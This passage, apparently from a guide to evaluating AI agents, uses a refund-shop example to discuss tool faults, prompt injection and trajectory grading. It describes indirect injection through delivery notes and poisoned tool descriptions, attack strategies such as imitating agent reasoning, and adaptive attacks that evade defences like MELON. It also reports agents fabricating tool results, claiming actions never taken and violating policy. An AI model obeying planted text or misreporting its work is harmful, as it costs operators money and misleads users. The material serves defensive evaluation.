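Agents reacted to the three loud faults in 91.3% of runs and to corrupted values in 58.8%. The true gap is probably wider, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs, where the call had succeeded. If they raise false alarms equally often when a value is wrong, the corruption caused a reaction in only (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8) = 44% of the runs that would not have had a false alarm. The same calculation gives 88% for loud faults.

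In the last column, Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model on the same task. Two clean runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the 59.6% for timeouts doesn't mean that timeouts ruined the other four runs in ten. The difference of about 4 points is within normal variation between runs. Only a missing tool clearly made recovery less likely.

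The baseline also ranges from 41.7% to 84.4% across models. A recovery rate of 60% would therefore be a serious loss for the model with the highest baseline but no loss for the model with the lowest.

The 60.4% for corrupted values offers limited reassurance, because the fault changed what the agent read but not the underlying data, and a wrong value may affect only what the agent tells the user. In the shop, a wrong price from `find_order` could go straight into `issue_refund`, which would write the error to the database.

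Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents that worked with files, databases and a local web server, and graded their answers instead of the end state. When a tool returned truncated but plausible data, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them access. One agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

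Some of that difference could have come from where in the task each fault occurred. To rule this out, they injected the faults at the same point and changed only the content of the reply. Misleading partial data still led to far more false answers than a denial did.

### When the agent is to blame

When `issue_refund` reports success without making the payment, the agent wrongly tells the customer that the refund was issued, because it has seen no evidence to the contrary. Only another call to `find_order` would show that there is no refund.

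He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, examined this problem in 1,191 faulted runs of τ-bench tasks. One of their four faults made an airline tool report a successful change to a reservation that it had left as it was. In the main analysis of this fault, the agent *adopted* the false result in 101 of 141 runs, meaning that it acted or spoke as if the change had happened. These runs divide as follows:

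| When contrary evidence reached the agent | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it first used the false result | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Evidence against the false result appeared in 44 of the 101 runs, but it came in time in only 17. Only those 17 runs support the claim that the agent believed the result despite contrary evidence. If a report gave only the 72% adoption rate, readers might apply that claim to all 101 runs.

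It isn't obvious that the refund agent should have to look for evidence that the payment went through, since under its contract the tool returns a confirmation number only if it did. It's reasonable to expect a careful agent to look anyway, but then the agent's failure is that it didn't verify the payment. If the shop wants the agent to look up the order after every payment, it should say so in the instructions and check for it in the trajectory.

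Whether an agent checks the reported change seems to matter a lot. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the reported change in all 29 of its runs, and adopted the false result in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs and adopted the false result every time. In a further test, He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back. Agents then read it back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and adopted the false result in all 115, up from 76.

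Kraishan tried a more general instruction, telling two related models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. It made no measurable difference. The two studies used different models and faults, but the shop would probably do better to name the record the agent should check than to ask it to be careful.

Another fault in SSCBench moved the return date of a round trip earlier, so that it conflicted with the outbound flight shown in the same reply. The agents adopted the wrong date in all 149 runs, even though the reply contained the evidence against it.

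Later corrections need separate grades. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false result by the end. But a refund agent may admit to a customer that her $42 refund failed and still not send her the money.

### Why most models scored near the ceiling

These results seem to conflict with those of Rabanser and colleagues, whose models mostly did about as well with tool faults as without them. The kind of fault explains part of the difference. About 90% of the faults in their tests were explicit failures, such as timeouts and server errors. Only 5% were incomplete or truncated replies, and none were plausible but wrong values.

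That can't be the whole explanation, because explicit errors also made up most of the faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected, yet the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. They tested two open-weight models, and the larger one (120 billion parameters) kept no more of its normal score, proportionally, than the smaller one (20 billion).

The two experiments also differed in how many faults reached the agent and how long they lasted. Rabanser and colleagues set a 20% chance of a fault on each call, but their software retried a failed call up to three times before passing the error to the agent. Their published code gives these retries a 70%, 50% and 30% chance of failing, so the agent met a fault on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent making ten calls would have about a one-in-five chance of meeting any fault, and the call after a fault would usually work.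 In the other experiment, most of the faults were permanent.

The near-ceiling scores are therefore good evidence that these models cope with occasional, brief errors, which fits Kraishan's result for timeouts. They don't show how the models handle wrong prices or long outages.

Permanent faults make some tasks impossible, so an agent that behaves well can still score low. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) avoids this problem by revising or removing cases from which no agent could recover. The shop should keep such cases, since outages happen, but change the success criterion. When `issue_refund` is down for the whole run, the agent succeeds if it pays nothing, opens a case in the staff queue and tells the customer that she hasn't received her refund yet.

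## Hostile inputs and prompt injection

When an outdated cache gives `find_order` the wrong price, the error is an accident, and the shop can estimate how often it happens and what it costs on average. An attacker looks for the error that costs the shop most. If a defence blocks one attempt, she can change it and try again, usually losing little by failing. Even if an agent resists 99 out of 100 kinds of attack, she can succeed by finding the remaining one, so calling the agent 99% secure would be wrong.

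*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, to make it act against its user or operator. It works because a language model takes in everything as text and has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*. A direct injection comes in the user's own message, while an indirect one comes in something else the agent reads.

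### Ways in

| Route | In the shop | Who could plant text there |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | The chat window | Any customer |
| Retrieved documents | The pages that `read_policy` draws on | Anyone who can edit them |
| Tool results | The delivery instructions that `find_order` returns with an order | Any customer, when placing the order |
| Tool descriptions | The text that tells the model what each tool does | Whoever supplies the tool |

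Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has also bought a toaster, which works. In the delivery instructions for the kettle, she writes a sentence to the shop's agent claiming that staff have approved a refund for the toaster. When she later reports the cracked kettle, `find_order` returns that sentence with the rest of the order, and the agent may take it for a note from the shop. The contract for `issue_refund` doesn't block the refund, because the toaster order exists and the amount is no more than she paid.

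False authority of this kind is only one class of attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, sorted the attacks from a public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful imitated the agent's own reasoning, so that the model might mistake the injected text for its own thinking and continue from it. Others told the agent to suspend its safety checks, or promised rewards and threatened punishments.

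*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each attack added a malicious tool to the agent's list but did not require the agent to call it. The tool's description gave a condition, a harmful action to carry out with a legitimate tool, and a plausible excuse. One description, for example, told the agent to change the recipient whenever it sent an email. Across 1,348 cases and 20 model settings, the attack succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time with OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases.

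The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. A comparison between routes is more likely to still apply. When Wang and colleagues took attacks written for tool results and put them in tool descriptions, almost none worked, because they lacked a condition that told the agent when to act. Each route therefore needs attacks written for it. The shop wrote its own five tool descriptions, so attacks through descriptions matter only if it adds a tool from another company. A fingerprint of the approved interface would catch a later edit, but not a description that was malicious from the start.

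### Three figures to report together

AgentDojo set the pattern for most later tests of indirect injection. It simulates four environments (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank), with 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attacker goals in total. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. In each one, the attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email. Code then inspects the environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it met the attacker's goal. AgentDojo doesn't use a judge model for this because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

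They report three figures:

- *Success on normal tasks* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
- *Success under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite the attack and without harmful side effects.
- The *attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which it meets the attacker's goal.

In 2024 the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when they were not under attack. Attacks lowered most models' success on user tasks by 10 to 25 percentage points. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for injections.

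More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because a weak model can fall for an injection and then fail to carry it out. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a lack of ability. Testers can check for this by giving the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo now includes this check. If the refund agent can't issue two refunds in one conversation even when a legitimate customer asks, its failure to do so under the toaster attack is weak evidence that it resists injection.

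An agent that refuses every message has an attack success rate of 0%, so judged on that figure alone it would look like the safest agent the shop could buy. It also scores 0% on the other two figures, because a bare refusal counts as a failure even when the request is forbidden.

An agent that ignores every instruction in a tool result is only a little better. `read_policy` may return "ask for a photo of the damage", which the agent should do. For this reason, AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test a guard model, includes helpful instructions from third parties. The shop can do the same by pairing each planted instruction with a genuine one that arrives by the same route.

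### Harm done and instructions followed

The agent in the toaster case could do any of these:

| What the agent does | Kettle task | Followed the planted text? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds only the kettle | Success | No | None |
| Refunds both | Failure | Yes | The shop loses the price of the toaster |
| Refunds the kettle, tries to refund the toaster and gets an error | Success | Yes | None this time |
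| Refunds neither and hands the case to staff | Failure | No | The customer waits |
| Refuses everything | Failure | No | The customer doesn't get the $42 she is owed |

AgentDojo would count only the second row as a successful attack, because it checks what changed in the environment. MCPTox would also count the third, because it records which tool the agent tries to call and with what arguments. The shop needs both counts, because the first measures what it lost and the second also includes attacks that failed only because the payment system was down.

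Mazumder and Lia also base their security rules on what the agent does. In their data-theft scenarios, the agent fails if it contacts the attacker's domain, even if its reply expresses suspicion.

The shop may want the agent to hand suspicious cases to staff. If so, the success criterion should allow these handovers, but the shop should count them separately, because an attacker who can trigger them at will can overwhelm the staff.

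### The number of attempts

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 2% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%. This is pass@k from the attacker's side, and it has the same complication. If some cases are easier to attack than others, the formula overstates the risk. Suppose half the shop's test cases have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half are immune:

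| Attempts per case | Every case at 2% | Half at 4%, half immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |

Published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same flattening. VentureBeat, citing the safety document Anthropic released with the model in February 2026 (its system card), reports that a single attack on the model as it operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success without safeguards would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts and been almost 100% by the 200th, so some scenarios probably resisted nearly every attack.

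In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

Attempts can also depend on one another, because an attacker learns from her failures and reuses whatever works. Dziemian and colleagues' competition shows both effects. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, saw the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. To win, a participant had to get the agent to take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final reply.

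Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.5, participants made about 12,000 attempts on 37 scenarios and broke 13 of them (35%) at least once. At the same success rate, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios if the attempts had been independent and evenly spread. Uneven effort may explain part of that gap, since participants chose their own targets.

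Successes also grew roughly in line with attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, at least half of those that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again. Someone who already has a working attack on Opus 4.5 therefore has a much higher chance of success than 0.5%.

The rate also depends on what the organisers count. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the entries that participants submitted for judging. The concealment rule also lowers the rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the rules for its reply. The shop loses the money whether or not the reply meets those rules, so it should count every harmful action.

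Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, now repeats it with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five rounds between January and August 2026 and describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in their production harnesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest, held in March and April 2025, that covered 22 models and also allowed direct attacks.

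### Attackers who adapt

Many defences do well against a fixed list of attacks but fail against attacks designed to beat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

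Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. On AgentDojo the difference was stark:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text (Prompt Sandwiching) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
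| Training the model on known attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |

The clearest example of adaptation is the attack on MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. The automated search had a 76% success rate against MELON without any information about how it worked. When given full details of the method, the search found attacks that stayed inactive during the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

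Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants together beat the defences every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Comparing hundreds of people with one program isn't a fair measure of individual skill, but the result is a good reason to have people attack the system in addition to running automated attacks.

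These rates show that the defences can fail, but they don't measure how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, and they accept that filters still stop unsophisticated attacks. Filters may be enough against a customer who tries to trick the agent over one toaster. A criminal group that can reuse one attack on thousands of orders has much more reason to persist.

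A low attack success rate on a fixed attack set is evidence only that the agent resists those particular attacks. The set may be too easy. All five agent configurations that Mazumder and Lia tested passed all ten of their basic injection scenarios, so those scenarios couldn't separate a strong agent from a weak one. A set of attacks collected from weak models will also make a strong model look safer than it is. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Fixed attacks are still useful after a repair, when the shop can replay the attack that got through and check that it now fails.

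Adaptive testing supports a stronger claim. It can show that a defence is broken, but a defence that survives may still fail against attackers who know more or try for longer. A useful report therefore states what the attackers knew, what feedback they got and how many tries they had. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, allows up to ten rounds against each defended agent and gives the attacker feedback on how the defence or the agent responded. The shop could give two engineers the agent's prompt and tool list for a week, then report how many of their attempts succeeded and how.

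Developers' own 2026 figures need the same details. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such attacks, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct and 97.13% of indirect attacks. If each indirect attack has a 2.87% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 24 independent attempts succeeds is about half.

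Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. It covers coding, computer use and browser use separately, which makes sense because Opus 4.6's results varied so widely. None of these tests used the shop's tools or prompt, so the results can help the shop choose a model but can't replace running its own attacks.

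### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

If no model resists every attack, the shop can reduce the damage by restricting what the agent can do. Dziemian and colleagues argue for this kind of defence, including designs that keep untrusted text from determining which actions the agent takes. At a 2% success rate per attempt, 1,000 attempts would produce about 20 wrong refunds. If `issue_refund` refused anything above $50 without staff approval, those refunds would cost at most $1,000. The tool's code enforces the limit, so text in a delivery note can't change it.

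The shop can test such limits without a model. A script simulates a completely hijacked agent by calling the five tools with the most damaging arguments it can find. It should try to refund orders without an identity check, look up other customers' addresses and make hundreds of small refunds in a row. Refunds without an identity check will succeed until the shop moves the check into `issue_refund`, and a daily limit would cap the small refunds.

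Attack success still needs to be measured when an agent's permissions are limited, because some harmful actions look just like its ordinary work. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose such actions. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, which any email assistant must be able to do. The toaster refund also looks ordinary, because it goes to a verified customer for an order she really placed. Tighter limits would also send more honest customers to staff, which would lower the success rate on normal tasks.

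## Scoring the trajectory as well as the outcome

A grader that checks only the shop's database will pass an agent that refunds the kettle without verifying the customer. The trajectory shows the omission, but it is hard to write a grader that catches it without also failing agents that do the work in an unexpected order.

### Comparing a run with a reference path

The simplest trajectory scores compare the agent's tool calls with a *reference path*, a series of calls known to complete the task. For the kettle, the path is `verify_identity`, `find_order`, `read_policy`, `issue_refund`. Consider four runs that depart from it but all end with one correct refund of $42:

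- Run A swaps the first two calls, so it looks up the order before it verifies the customer.
- Run B omits `verify_identity`.
- Run C calls `verify_identity` only after it has paid.
- Run D calls `find_order` twice but otherwise follows the reference.

Runs A and D are harmless, while runs B and C send money to someone whose identity the agent hasn't checked.

| Score | Run A: swapped calls | Run B: no verification | Run C: verification after payment | Run D: repeated lookup |
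|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| In-order match | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Precision of calls | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Recall of calls | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rule: verify before refunding | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Only the rule in the last row passes both harmless runs and fails the other two.

*Exact match* passes a run only if it makes the same calls in the same order as the reference. It fails all four runs here and is fair only when a task has a single valid procedure. *GRAFT* (2026), a study of tool planning, lists exact match as its strictest metric. *In-order match* allows other calls between the reference calls. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on spatial analysis, uses a version that allows harmless extra steps, such as checking the data. With extra calls allowed, run D passes but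 run A still fails.

*Precision* is the share of the agent's calls that match the reference, and *recall* is the share of reference calls that the agent made. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *AuditKIT*, which presents a software library for evaluations, pair each call in the run with at most one call in the reference. If m is the number of pairs,

precision = m / (calls in the run)

recall = m / (calls in the reference).

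Run B makes three calls, all of them in the reference, so its precision is 3/3 and its recall is 3/4. Neither figure depends on order, which is why run C gets full marks.

Both figures depend on what counts as a match. AuditKIT can require identical arguments, allow extra ones or compare only tool names. If it compares only names, a refund on somebody else's order would match the reference. GRAFT has a metric that compares only the sets of tools used, so a second `issue_refund` call would not change the score. The figures also depend on how calls are paired. Arora and colleagues found that several popular evaluation tools take the first match they find for each call, which can reject a correct run when one call fits two places in the reference. AuditKIT looks for the pairing with the most matches.

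*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the length of the longer sequence to compare runs of different lengths. Run A has a distance of 2 (0.5 after the division) because two calls have to change. Run B has a distance of 1 (0.25) because it lacks only `verify_identity`. Run B's violation therefore scores as closer to the reference than Run A's harmless swap.

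Better weights don't fix this. Keren and colleagues found that equal weights grouped together tool sequences that differed in important ways. They assign a weight of 0.33 to replacing a tool with one that does a similar job, 0.66 to replacing it with another of the same type (both reading or both writing), and 1 to any other edit. Since `verify_identity` and `find_order` both only read, run A's distance is 0.66 + 0.66 = 1.32, still more than run B's 1. Raj and colleagues also give later differences more weight, because early exploration is often harmless. In the refund task the identity check comes first, so omitting it would get the lowest weight.

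*Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar measure, which divides the length of the longest series of calls that two paths share in the same order by the length of the longer path. Runs A, B and C all score 3/4. Measures like these are better suited to showing how much an agent's path varies between runs, where neither path has to be correct.

A team can also list several valid paths and score each run against the closest one. Arora and colleagues call this measure optimistic because the grader picks the path after seeing the run.

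The reference path of tool calls may be wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) rescored 33,583 trajectories from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shop tools. In 360 of the 945 tasks that code could check (38%), the reference path contradicted the user's request, for example by naming a different product. Grading against the reference paths would have lowered the agents' measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

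### Rules about what the agent must and must not do

The shop can list the few actions that matter instead of prescribing a whole path. A *required action* must appear somewhere in the run, and a *forbidden action* must not. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test includes a list of required calls. A similar list for the shop's tools would pass runs A and D and fail run B. But it would also pass run C, because it doesn't specify when the calls must happen.

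An *order constraint* requires one action to come before another. GRAFT scores a local version, checking whether each pair of neighbouring calls respects the known dependencies between tools. This can miss a violation, as in Run B, which skips verification. Its two neighbouring pairs, `find_order` then `read_policy` and `read_policy` then `issue_refund`, both occur in the reference path. The constraint has to cover the whole run to catch the omission.

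A rule that only requires `verify_identity` to come before `issue_refund` would pass an agent that runs the check, finds that the details don't match and issues the refund anyway. A better rule requires every `issue_refund` call to follow a `verify_identity` call that returned a match for the customer who placed the order being refunded.

Even this rule has a gap if `find_order` returns the delivery address. An agent that looks up the order first could then copy the postcode into `verify_identity`, and that part of the check would succeed whoever was asking. Run A is harmless only if the email address and postcode came from the customer's message, so the rule should require that too.

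Code can check all of this in a recorded trajectory at almost no cost. It should count attempted refunds as well as completed ones, since an unverified refund that timed out is still a breach. If the log is missing a call's arguments, the grader should report that it couldn't apply the rule. AuditKIT leaves such scores blank so a gap in the log doesn't count as a failure by the agent.

### Milestones and partial credit

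*Milestones* are intermediate results that a run should reach, such as a verified customer or a located order, and the run earns credit for each one it reaches. Anthropic recommends partial credit because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

Milestones can show where runs go wrong. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark that scores tool calls as well as final answers. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) adapts it so that agents have to search for tools before calling them. An agent built on GPT-5.5 found 75.2% of the tools it needed, called 68.0% of them and made 66.0% of the required calls with the right arguments. Most of the loss therefore came from the search. In one run, the agent made a single broad search that missed the tools for two of its three subtasks. It then answered from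 memory and made up links to learning resources.

The study also gave the agent written lessons from its earlier tasks. Lessons from successes raised the precision of its calls from 50.5% to 56.2%. With lessons from failures, precision was 49.0%, but the agent found more of the right tools. Final-answer accuracy didn't differ significantly (72.2% and 71.0%), so scoring only the answers would have missed these effects.

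Partial credit is risky when one of the steps is a safeguard. If the shop gives one point each for verifying the customer, finding the order, reading the policy and paying the right amount, run B gets three points out of four. So does an agent that completes the first three steps and then hands the case to staff without paying. The handover takes a few minutes of staff time, but run B's unverified refund could go to a thief. A serious violation should therefore set the score to zero, whatever else the run achieved. Partial credit should also stay out of the success rate, because two half-finished refunds are not equivalent to one completed refund.

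### Judge models as readers of trajectories

Judge models can assess qualities that are hard to express as a path or a rule, such as whether an agent gathered enough evidence before giving advice. TRAJECT-Bench uses a judge model when it has no reference path.

The judge reads the trajectory as text. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) gives its judge the user's request, a reference path, each of the agent's tool calls with its arguments and result, and the final response. The prompt describes the reference path as one valid solution among others. The judge returns a score from 0 to 10 and yes-or-no verdicts on whether the agent chose reasonable tools, called them in a reasonable order and used the results correctly.

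*AgriGym* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric without a reference path. Its agents advise on plant health by inspecting photos and searching a knowledge base, and many routes can lead to sound advice. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, used 286 different sequences of actions. The judge gives up to 4 points for the answer and up to 6 for the process, with the process points split among evidence use, trajectory quality, efficiency and image use.

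Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each dimension. This could help because a judge that scores everything at once may let its impression of one dimension affect the rest. That may have happened in AgriGym, where the average scores for use of evidence and trajectory quality differ by no more than 0.01 for eight of the ten models, though the two qualities may also simply go together. Anthropic also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when the trajectory lacks the information, so that it doesn't have to guess.

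A judge can miss an error if its input leaves out the evidence. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, so that a request about London, for example, fetched the weather in Manchester. The agent could have noticed the mismatch and repeated the call. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the change raised the failure rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, as measured by code that checked the calls, their arguments and the values in the answer. Measured by a majority vote of three judge models, the failure rate rose by only 2.5 points.

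The judges compared the answer with a reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describes the task but gives no temperatures. They marked most answers wrong with or without the fault. A judge that also reads the tool results would probably do better, though Gurram didn't test one on these pairs.

Judges with the full record make mistakes too. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) gave their judge the policy, the correct solution and the complete conversation. Some of its false alarms came from harmless differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". Results also depend on the judge model. In AgriGym, GPT-4o gave one agent's trajectories an average process score of 1.76, while Qwen3-VL-8B gave them 1.28.

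Cao and colleagues also had the judge identify the turn in which each failure occurred. This is especially useful for long trajectories, because a person can check the reported failure without reading everything. Code confirmed about 90% of the judge's reports of unnecessary or forbidden calls by comparing the agent's actions with the expected ones. The 90% figure doesn't cover violations the judge missed, which people can find only by reading the trajectories independently.

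Where code can verify the outcome, a judge's verdict shouldn't replace that check. AuditKIT never lets a judge overrule a verified result, but it records cases where the two disagree. The shop could read those trajectories first, since either the judge or the outcome check must be wrong.

### Whether the path should count at all

Anthropic argues that requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. It usually prefers to grade what the agent produced. It cites a flight-booking task in τ²-bench in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers the solution better for the user.

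That example has two complications. τ²-bench grades mostly by the end state, so a fixed outcome can be too rigid, just as a fixed path can. Also, a loophole that helps the customer may not be what the company wants, since a refund agent that used one would please customers at the shop's expense.

The case for grading the path is that a correct end state can hide violations. Keren and colleagues note that τ-bench can also check an agent's actions and messages, but that most tasks leave these checks out of the main score. Cao and colleagues added their own. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task and counted a success only if their judge, GPT-5, found no violation in six areas. The agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the user's wishes and answer the user's questions. In their notation,

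U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆,

where U is 1 if the run passes the benchmark and each I is 1 if the run has no violation in that area. A single violation therefore makes U′ zero.

| Retail tasks | Success by τ-bench | Success without violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Between 27% and 78% of successful runs contained at least one violation, depending on the model and task set. Mistral ranks above Kimi by outcome alone but below it when violations are counted. Counting violations also lowers GPT-5's pass^4 on the retail tasks from 0.58 to 0.24.

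These figures count a misquoted rule the same as a forbidden payment, so they don't measure how often agents behave dangerously. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases themselves and confirmed 94% to 95% as real violations. About a third of GPT-5's errors were actions that broke the policy, and most of the others were misstatements or promises it didn't keep. The researchers also found that some runs passed by accident because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, before the agent could carry it out.

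Luo and colleagues found a smaller gap between result and process. In 8,188 trajectories from Qwen3-VL-8B, 13.84% had an adequate answer but an inadequate process, and 4.26% had the reverse. These percentages depend on the thresholds for adequacy, which were 3 of 4 points for the answer and 4 of 6 for the process. Both kinds of mismatch are useful to know about because an agent that gathers the right evidence but draws the wrong conclusion needs a different fix from one that guesses correctly.

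In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied what a pass-or-fail verdict misses when agents order tests, drugs and referrals. They ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of these tasks, the differences included codes, doses or other clinical values. The benchmark still gave the same verdict on all five runs in 22 of the 43.

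That verdict was a failure in all 22, but it covered several faults. Some orders had the wrong content, some runs placed no order, and others sent theirs to an address that the real record server rejects, even though the benchmark told the agent that the order had gone through. Because none of the 22 passed, they aren't evidence of harmful orders hidden behind a pass.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two small, compressed models, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents. Their results also lend some support to Anthropic's position. In a working record system, the orders would be part of the outcome, and a detailed comparison of the records would reveal most of these differences without a trajectory score. It would not show whether the agent had checked the customer's identity, because that check leaves no trace in the shop's database.

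### Results from tools that never ran

Agents sometimes report the result of a tool they never used. Gurram calls this *fabricated tool use* and counts a trajectory as a case if the final answer claims a tool result but no tool returned any output. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B. The true rates may be higher, since this rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

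The harness caused much of the problem. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. This happened in 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs in which no tool was executed. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with its native tool-call format. The rates therefore describe these models, most of them now old, in one harness.

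A grader that compares only text can give credit for invented answers. On the same 306 trajectories, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program searched its answers for words from the reference, and 5.6% when Gurram's code checked the calls and values. The invented answers mentioned the right city or event, which was enough to pass the word search.

In the shop, a database check would catch an invented payment but not an invented lookup. The agent could skip `read_policy`, tell a customer that she has 30 days to report damage, and happen to be right. To catch this, the grader can trace each factual claim in the agent's messages to an earlier tool result. A confirmation number should appear in a reply from `issue_refund`, and a deadline should appear in the text from `read_policy`. Code can match numbers and dates, and a judge model can check the rest. The grader also needs to match each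 promise to a later tool call. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes agreed to do something after the user confirmed it, then never made the call.

The same gap between words and actions limits what a grader can learn from a model's stated reasoning. The harness logs each tool call when it runs the tool, but the model writes its own reasoning, and nothing forces that text to match what the model did or why. The model could write "identity confirmed" without having checked. AgriGym records the agent's stated reasons for choosing each tool, and a judge that reads them might give credit for a good explanation of a poor search.

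Scoring rules should therefore use the logged calls and results. The agent's reasoning is more useful for debugging, where an engineer can start from a line such as "the customer sounds genuine, so I'll skip the check". Scoring only actions has a drawback, which Cao and colleagues accept: the grader can't detect a flawed inference that still leads to the right actions. The log also has to be specific about arguments. Gurram's harness stored both the arguments the model wrote and those the tool received, and only the second set explains what the tool did.

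### How far written rules settle the dispute

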